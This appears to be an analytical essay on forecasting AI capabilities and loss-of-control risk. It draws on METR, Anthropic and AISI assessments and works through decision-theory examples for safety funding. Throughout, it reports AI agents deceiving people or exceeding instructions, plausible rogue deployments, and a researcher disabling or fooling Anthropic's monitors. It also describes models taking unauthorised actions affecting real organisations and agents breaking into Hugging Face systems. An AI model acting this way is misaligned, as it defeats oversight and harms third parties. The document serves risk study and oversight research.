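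Cotra made the same forecast in January 2026. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40, so an outcome of one work week (40 hours) is near the top of the range she thought likely. At the recent pace, going from 24 to 40 hours takes under three months. One forecaster's result is weak evidence, especially as METR changed its tasks during the year, but an error of under three months is much smaller than that of Steinhardt's forecasters, who were off by three years on when AI would score 50% on MATH.

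Two other predictions seem to have erred in the opposite direction. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that AI would progress very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours that month. In March 2026, after seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra decided that her January forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That now looks too high, though a newer model could still reach it. So it is no longer safe to assume that forecasters always underestimate AI, and correcting for that might make a good forecast worse.

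### What eleven weeks inside Anthropic added

These forecasts all relied mainly on public information. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a rare chance to see how much more outsiders can learn with greater access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models.

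METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's capability index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months.

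The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rate look more impressive.

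Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 estimate is probably the better starting point for forecasting AI in general, but it could be dangerously low for somebody worried about what Anthropic might build next year.

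Outsiders seem to have been able to work out much of this for themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated the acceleration on its index at about 1.7 times in a system card, and that adding newer internal models raised this to 1.9. That change is small compared with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models were more useful as evidence against a single jump at Mythos.

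Access probably helped most with explaining the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Brinsa adds that one employee thought hiring was the biggest factor and that the staff had no consensus. In informal polls, staff estimated an average speed-up of about twelvefold in their own work, but a researcher who writes experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait for the same training run. Nobody could have separated these explanations using benchmark scores alone. The cause matters for forecasting because AI that speeds up AI research could keep increasing the pace, while a burst of hiring would not.

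However, readers cannot check this part because of Anthropic's redactions. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, which is reassuring. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert who would have chosen a different one cannot use that evidence to argue for it.

A forecaster would also have drawn different conclusions from the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Someone who trusted the public version would have seen almost no chance of a more than twofold speed-up, while someone who saw the doubts in the private version might have given it a one-in-three chance. By early November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the public learned of the possibility within about three months.

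METR's findings changed some minds more than others. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, because he had already taken seriously what people inside the companies were saying. He was right this time, but someone who believes every alarming statement from a developer will sometimes be wrong. An independent check is therefore useful even when it confirms what the company said.

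### Whether the same facts produce agreement

Anthropic surveyed its staff and the American public in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about what it would do next. Ninety-one percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

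That gap may exist mainly because staff have watched several generations of models improve and expect more of the same, while most people think about the product in front of them. Ignorance of today's AI explains the gap less well, since it should also have made the groups disagree about the present. Staff also know about unreleased models and planned training runs, and a question about current abilities might not reveal that knowledge. And people who expect little from AI are less likely to join an AI company, or to stay. More visibility would help fill in the missing information but wouldn't change who chooses to work at Anthropic.

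Experts disagree too. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates don't contradict Anthropic's staff, because a single Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar. But anyone who expects AI to take over AI research within a couple of years would find them very late. The panel answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, and the institute's earlier superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so there is some reason to expect the dates to move earlier again.

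Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. November's arguments over AI progress were an example. Mowshowitz took METR's findings to mean that AI was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration implied superintelligence within a year. Two weeks later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argued that *AI 2027* had overestimated AI by a factor of more than a hundred.

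Mowshowitz was comparing how much AI had sped up research, while Naam was comparing the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. His ratios imply that this length was only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. An estimate for the best models, converted from their capability index scores, was nearly 27 hours. When he matched the models more fairly, the converted estimates were still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

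Part of this difference comes from measuring the horizon at 80% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was perhaps two hours, about ten times their 80% horizon. The agents probably failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions from the researcher or an impossible task, and a few such failures sharply reduce an 80% horizon.

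Even so, two hours is only a twentieth of a 40-hour week. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's tasks often require knowledge of the project and a sense of what would be useful. METR has found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI, where the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index both fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

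How much this should change a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. A factor of twenty is about 4.3 doublings, so if horizons on real research grow as fast as METR's, real work lags the benchmark by about 16 months at the recent pace. That delay is little reason to relax. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the question, but OpenAI and Google could do much to settle it by publishing the same figures regularly for another year.

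## From capability forecasts to forecasts of losing control

A forecast of losing control of AI has to cover what AI systems will be able to do and when, whether they will act against their developers' wishes, and whether the developers will stop them if they do. Knowing exactly when AI will be able to run a year-long research project would not answer the last two questions. Outsiders know much less about how AI systems will behave than about what they can do, so even a very good capability forecast can leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

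### Multiplying three probabilities

An AI system can cause a catastrophe against its developers' intentions only if it is able to cause the harm, it tries, and the safeguards fail. Trying doesn't require malice, since a system might do something dangerous while recklessly pursuing an ordinary task. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used a similar breakdown, weighing the capabilities, behavioural traits and safeguards of Anthropic's models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

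The chance of catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and trying)

Suppose a forecaster is thinking about next year's best model. The table gives her best guess for each probability and a range she thinks very likely contains the right answer. The numbers are invented.

| | Low | Best guess | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to cause the harm | 30% | 50% | 70% | 2.3 |
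| Would try | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 200 |
| Safeguards would fail | 10% | 20% | 50% | 5 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.003% | 0.2% | 7% | 2,300 |

If the three errors are independent and measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits multiplication, her doubts about whether the model would try account for about 89% of the variance in her answer. Her doubts about its ability account for about 2%, so a perfect capability forecast would leave her almost as uncertain as before.

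Evidence about capability can establish that the risk is low only when a model is almost certainly too weak to cause a catastrophe. If testers can show that the chance it is able to cause one is below 1%, the risk is also below 1%, however badly the model behaves and however poor the safeguards are. Once models improve, this evidence is no longer enough, so capability forecasts are mostly useful for predicting when people will have to start relying on something else.

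The three probabilities also affect one another. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test or deceiving a monitor. If the chance that it is able rises from 10% to 90%, and the chance that safeguards fail rises from 10% to 50% as a result, the risk becomes 45 times as large. A forecaster who updated only the first number would expect a ninefold increase.

### What METR found at four companies

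In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also says they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

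The evidence was strongest on ability, for which METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, the skills a rogue deployment would need most. A forecast of this risk based on software benchmarks alone would probably have been too high.

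It was harder to judge whether agents would try. METR collected incidents from public documents and from the companies, looked for cheating in its own tests, and considered what the companies' training rewarded. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power.

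These findings support quite different forecasts. If agents cheat only to finish a given task, the harm will probably be frequent but limited, and developers will have many chances to learn from it. An agent that wanted lasting power would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety. METR put little weight on misbehaviour benchmarks or staged demonstrations, and gets some of its evidence as a by-product of capability testing instead. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted that its time-horizon runs had also informed its view of how readily recent models cheat.

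To test safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do anything hard, and monitors can read it, so METR thought models would find the same attack very difficult.

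That reassurance may not last. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening (AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). METR had warned in May that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. A forecaster who assumes that safeguards will keep working as well as they do now is probably too optimistic.

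### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

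In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it had. Anthropic bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and its tests of their alignment. It judges that each of these four arguments alone makes hidden misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and that together they make it very unlikely.

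Whether the arguments add up in this way depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each argument rests on evidence that is half as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is not. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 1.5%. If all four depend on one fact, such as the model behaving well whenever it thinks people are watching, they count as one, and the chance falls only to about 11%. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

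Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

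The reviewers saw an internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Visibility into private information changed a judgement about safeguards that capability testing could not have corrected.

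A year earlier, METR (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in its review of the pilot sabotage report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models were not very capable. It also thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, but that judgment again relied largely on the model's limited capability. Time horizons grew roughly tenfold in the year between the two reviews, so the argument from limited capability is quickly getting weaker, and neither review found evidence about alignment strong enough to replace it.

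A rating of "low" also makes a poor forecast, because nobody can calculate a Brier score for it and two people who agree on the word may have probabilities of 0.1% and 3% in mind. METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it, which suggests they would also disagree about how quickly the risk will rise.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

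In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the discussion about checking companies' safety claims is premature, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for companies to make claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about this risk.

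An auditor who confirmed that a company ran the tests it promised would therefore establish little. Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists, by proposing hypotheses about a model, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

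She expects three groups to benefit. Companies would learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult to do privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. And everyone could see which evaluators are careful and which are too friendly to the companies that give them access.

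METR's October review supports her argument. If private examples made expert reviewers think less of Anthropic's monitoring, readers who had only the public report were probably too confident in the monitoring and had no way to find out. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November assessment are in much the same position.

However, there are some good reasons to withhold evidence. A detailed account of how METR's researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors would make it easier for other people, or a future model trained on the account, to do the same. Publishing a test can ruin it for the same reason. Some evidence about risk could also help competitors move faster. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. When METR investigated a hacking incident at Hugging Face (discussed below), it described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

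Her case is stronger for results than for working details. A company could publish how often its monitors miss staged misbehaviour, and how it ran the test, without saying which tricks worked. Outsiders could then better estimate whether safeguards would fail, although another laboratory would not have enough detail to repeat the test.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Companies typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. If a model does something terrible once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but it would almost certainly happen within ten million queries in real use.

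In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that it handled properly every time might still have a probability of one in ten thousand. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

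Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same proportion. Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in ten thousand. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Taking off another third for each further tenfold increase gives a probability of about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer could learn from 1,000 apparently safe queries that trouble was likely after release.

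Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000 attempts to misuse a model, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also ran a test closer to loss of control. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. Using only test sets in which the model never preferred the bad answer, they predicted how often it would prefer that answer under other prompts. Their typical error was a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

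An error of elevenfold is still large, but it is good enough to distinguish a behaviour that will happen every day from one that will probably never happen. The method depends on some strong assumptions, though:

- The test queries must come from the same distribution as the real ones. People who adapt their attacks to the model, or use it for new kinds of work, break this assumption.
- The pattern in the ten worst test queries must continue far beyond the test. The experiments checked this for deployments up to a thousand times larger, and real deployments can be much larger than that.
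- Answers to multiple-choice questions must say something about what a model does when it can act freely, which Jones and colleagues themselves doubted.

Two of Anthropic's investigations suggest how much the first assumption matters. After Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. But in nine of 43 runs in tests by AISI, or about one in five, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that the testers had not authorised and that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

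The two rates differ so much mainly because the situations were different. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and ran the tests without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had neither the opportunity nor a reason to do anything similar. Anyone who assumed that the first rate applied to Claude in general would have been wrong about AISI's tests by a factor of about 25 million. Knowing where and how people will use a model may therefore improve a forecast more than testing the model on another million ordinary queries.

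Forecasting would be even harder for a model that deliberately behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Its elicitation probabilities could be practically zero throughout the test, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues suggest also running their method on live use, where test conditions are less likely to differ from real ones. Only developers hold the records of that use, so outsiders would depend on them to publish the results.

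### Whether information narrows disagreement

Forecasters have disagreed about the risk by a factor of ten or more, even after long discussions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier for its poor predictions about mathematics, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other global risks. They forecast first alone and then in teams, explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade one another over several months.

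In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

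The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group of 22 participants and a more focused design. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

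The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. METR's findings in May 2026 come close to this crux but do not settle it. Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but they could not protect it from a determined effort to shut it down.

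Such alarming evidence would change so little because the two groups start from very different probabilities. Suppose both agree that some new finding is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it is not. The concerned group should then raise its probability of catastrophe from 20% to 43%, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.12% to 0.36%. The gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to more than 40, even though they interpreted the evidence in the same way. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the finding would have to be about 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe.

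The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong. This is encouraging for people who favour making AI progress visible in advance, because evidence about the speed of progress should be relevant to that question.

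So far the evidence has not shown which group to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 predictions that had come due. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. That should probably have changed the sceptics' views more, since slow progress was one of their reasons for expecting little danger this century, but it is not direct evidence of whether advanced AI will try to cause harm.

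### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a hacking incident involved OpenAI agents and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, and published its findings in August.

METR had anticipated something like this. Its May report described agents that exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task, for example by escaping the restricted environments in which companies run them. Its explicit prediction, however, concerned rogue deployments, and an agent can break into another company's systems without trying to set one up. METR deserves credit for a timely warning, but the warning cannot be scored as a forecast because it did not specify a kind of target and the report's summary gave no probability.

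The incident and others like it did affect opinion. Cotra wrote in September that the recent wave of incidents, together with an apparent acceleration in AI progress, had convinced some researchers and industry leaders that the danger was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some of their training to work on safety. Cotra does not separate the effect of the incidents from that of faster progress. Someone who already expected agents to behave this way also had little reason to change their estimate when the incidents happened.

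How much an incident should change a forecast depends on why it happened, and people can disagree about the cause even when they have the facts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. By September Anthropic had judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that the systems they broke into were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. If the cause was a misconfiguration, fixing it would have solved most of the problem, but if the models were misaligned, they might behave just as recklessly elsewhere, and forecasters should raise their estimates of how often the models will try something dangerous.

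Even the second reading is much weaker evidence that models want lasting power. This may partly explain why METR's reviewers still called the risk from Anthropic's models low in October while many people in the industry were becoming more worried. The review covered existing models, while much of the worry was about what more capable models would do with the same habits.

Forecasters could measure how the next incident affects their beliefs much better if they wrote down beforehand how likely they think an agent is to break into an outside company's systems by a given date, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that happened. The participants in the 2023 collaboration answered conditional questions of this kind. Such answers would let researchers check whether people changed their minds as much as they had said they would.

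## When a better forecast improves safety spending

A forecast of losing control of AI is useful to a safety funder only if it changes what she does. Bostrom expected better forecasts to increase investment in situations where people most need solutions, such as when AI is hard to control. Basic decision theory helps to work out when such forecasts would be useful, and how useful.

### The value of information

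The value of information is how much better the expected result is when people decide after learning something rather than before. For a perfect forecast,

value of information = E[max U] − max E[U]

Here U measures how good the outcome of an action is in a given state, E is the average over states weighted by their probabilities, and max is the value for the best action. E[max U] is therefore the average result for a funder who learns the state before choosing the best action, and max E[U] is the best average result for a funder who has to choose without knowing the state. The difference is never negative, because a funder who learns the state can still do what she would have done without knowing it. It is zero if one action is best in every state.

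Suppose a catastrophe would cause losses of 100 and a safety programme costs 4, measured in the same unit. The programme does much more good if AI is hard to control.

| | Hard to control | Easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this state | 20% | 80% |
| Risk without the programme | 30% | 2% |
| Risk with the programme | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss avoided | 20 | 1 |
| Net benefit after paying 4 | 16 | −3 |

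Without a forecast, a funder does best by funding the programme, which gives her 0.2 × 16 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.8 on average. With a perfect forecast, she would fund it only in the hard state and average 0.2 × 16 = 3.2. The forecast is therefore worth 2.4, more than half the cost of the programme.

All of that gain comes from money she saves in the easy state. Following the forecast instead of always funding the programme raises the chance of catastrophe from 2.8% to 3.6%. For a funder who would otherwise have done nothing, the same forecast cuts the chance from 7.6% to 3.6%. Bostrom's hope of more investment where it matters fits this second funder, who underestimates the danger, much better than the first.

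The result also depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss were more than 400 instead of 100, the programme would be worth funding even in the easy state, so the forecast would have no value for this decision. Many people who worry about human extinction would put the loss far above 400 times anything in the table. For them, forecasts should be useful mainly for choosing between programmes or deciding when to spend a limited budget, and much less for deciding whether to fund safety at all.

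Real forecasts are imperfect. Suppose a warning appears 80% of the time when AI is hard to control and 20% of the time when it is easy. Funding the programme only after a warning yields

0.2 × 0.8 × 16 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 2.08

This is 1.28 better than funding without a forecast, so the imperfect warning is worth a little over half as much as a perfect one. The funder should act on warnings even though half of them would be false alarms, because she loses 16 if she misses a hard state and only 3 if she acts on a false alarm.

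The value of a forecast also depends on what she believed beforehand. If she had given the hard state a 5% chance, she would not have funded the programme, and a perfect forecast would be worth 0.8. At 90%, she would have funded it anyway and almost certainly been right, so the forecast would be worth only 0.3. Its value peaks at about 2.5 when she gives the hard state a 16% chance, where she is nearly indifferent between funding the programme and not funding it. Visibility therefore most helps funders who are close to changing their minds, who may not be those who follow AI most closely.

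Because the example counts everything in money and the funder is neutral about risk, 2.4 is also the most she should pay for the perfect forecast (its buying price). For funders who dislike risk, the gain in expected utility and the buying price can rank sources of information differently. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives examples with a standard form of risk aversion in which the two rankings agree within one decision, but not always across different decisions. A government comparing better AI forecasts with better flood forecasts could get different answers from the two measures.

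### When the forecast comes late

Now suppose that waiting for the forecast halves the programme's effect, perhaps because researchers need time to learn the field. In the hard state, the programme then cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, for a net benefit of 6. In the easy state, it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, for a net loss of 3.5.

| Policy | If waiting costs nothing | If waiting halves the effect |
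|---|---|---|
| Fund at once, without a forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait for a perfect forecast | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Wait for the imperfect warning | 2.08 | 0.4 |

The perfect forecast is still worth waiting for, but waiting for the imperfect one is now worse than acting without a forecast. Waiting for the perfect forecast is better whenever the late programme keeps more than 40% of its effect. For the imperfect forecast, the threshold is 62%.

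Greater accuracy can make up for some delay, but only if the improvement is large. If waiting halves the effect of funding and the warning still catches 80% of hard states, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to below 6% for waiting to be better than funding immediately. Experts still disagree so much about loss of control that a forecast this accurate would be surprising in the next few years. Issuing a mediocre warning some months earlier looks easier and might do more good.

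A funder can also pay for a programme in stages instead of waiting or committing everything at once. Suppose she could spend 1 now on hiring a small team, and the remaining 3 only if a warning came, without making the programme less effective. This would yield 2.4 with the perfect forecast and 1.4 with the imperfect one, both better than funding the whole programme at once. Real programmes may be harder to split, since a team with no promise of further money may leave. But if a cheap start preserves most of the benefit, a funder has good reason to pay for it before the evidence arrives.

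### Why the riskiest case may not deserve the most money

Money should go where an extra unit of it reduces risk most, which may not be where risk is highest. An example is a third state in which AI is so hard to control that the programme has no effect.

| | Hopeless | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Risk without the programme | 60% | 30% | 2% |
| Risk with the programme | 60% | 10% | 1% |
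| Net benefit | −4 | 16 | −3 |

A funder who spent only in the hopeless state, the most dangerous one, would waste her money every time and average −0.4. If she could tell the dangerous states from the easy one, but not the hopeless state from the hard one, she would average 2.8. If she could tell all the states apart, she would average 3.2. Confusing the hopeless and hard states lowers her average only slightly because the programme is cheap compared with what it achieves in the hard state. The loss would be much larger if she had money for one programme and had to choose between two AI projects, one hopeless and one hard.

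Returns also diminish within a state. The first 4 units of money cut the risk in the hard state from 30% to 10%. If another 4 would cut it only to 7%, they would avoid an expected loss of 3 and not be worth spending, although a 10% risk of catastrophe is still terrible. Writing r(x) for the risk after spending x and C for the cost of a catastrophe, the funder should stop where

−C · r′(x) = 1

At that point, another unit of money avoids just one unit of expected loss.

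Bostrom's phrase "particularly needed" could mean either that the danger is great or that the money would do a lot of good. His claim is reliable only in the second sense. A forecast that gives only the probability of catastrophe leaves out how much good the money would do, which a funder also has to know. The exercise in which a METR researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors was more useful to funders because it identified specific weaknesses that someone could pay to fix.

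Whether a state is hopeless also depends on what people are willing to do. Suppose a pause in development would cost 20 and cut the risk in the hopeless state from 60% to 20%, perhaps by giving researchers time to find a different approach. A funder or government with a perfect forecast could then use the pause in the hopeless state and the programme in the hard one, raising the average result from 3.2 to 5.2. Forecasts are worth more to people with more options, so a government that could slow development would gain more from them than a charity that can only pay for research.

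### Ord on doing the right work at the right time

Waiting can also help in a way these examples leave out, because people understand a problem better when it is close. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) calls the difficulty of understanding distant problems "nearsightedness". (Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) Somebody who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that it was the wrong approach, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

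He thought other kinds of work were worth more early:

- Course setting means finding out which problems matter and redirecting effort towards them. The longer people go in the wrong direction, the more they waste.
- Self-improvement includes training, better management and political influence, all of which pay off for longer if they come sooner.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work.

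He also considered serial depth. Some research has to go through many stages in order, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. He was least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. In a footnote, Bostrom raises the related possibility that safety work is harder than capability work to divide among many people. If so, money spent late would help AI progress more than it would help efforts to control AI.

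Ord advised concentrating on growth and direction first, then building up flexible resources, and leaving most specialist research until later. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was real, or that gave the field enough academic credibility to grow. This order depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a subgroup of leading AI researchers put that date at 2050.

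In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord put transformative AI about a decade away, in the mid-2030s. That is only a few years earlier than the survey's 2040, though the milestones are not quite the same. The time remaining has shrunk since 2014 mostly because years have passed. Somebody who followed Ord's advice should by now have moved a good deal of effort from recruitment to research, even if she had never changed her forecast.

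It is hard to say whether his allocation was right, because nobody can observe how the other one would have turned out. The responses to the essay are a few people's opinions. When the forum that hosts it featured it again in January 2026, a moderator asked whether the community should have invested more in growth over the previous decade, at the expense of research. One reader thought so, because the community still had too little of the talent and power that big problems require. In 2014, another reader had objected that a movement needs real research to build itself around, and that concrete work teaches things that abstract planning cannot.

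### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early AI

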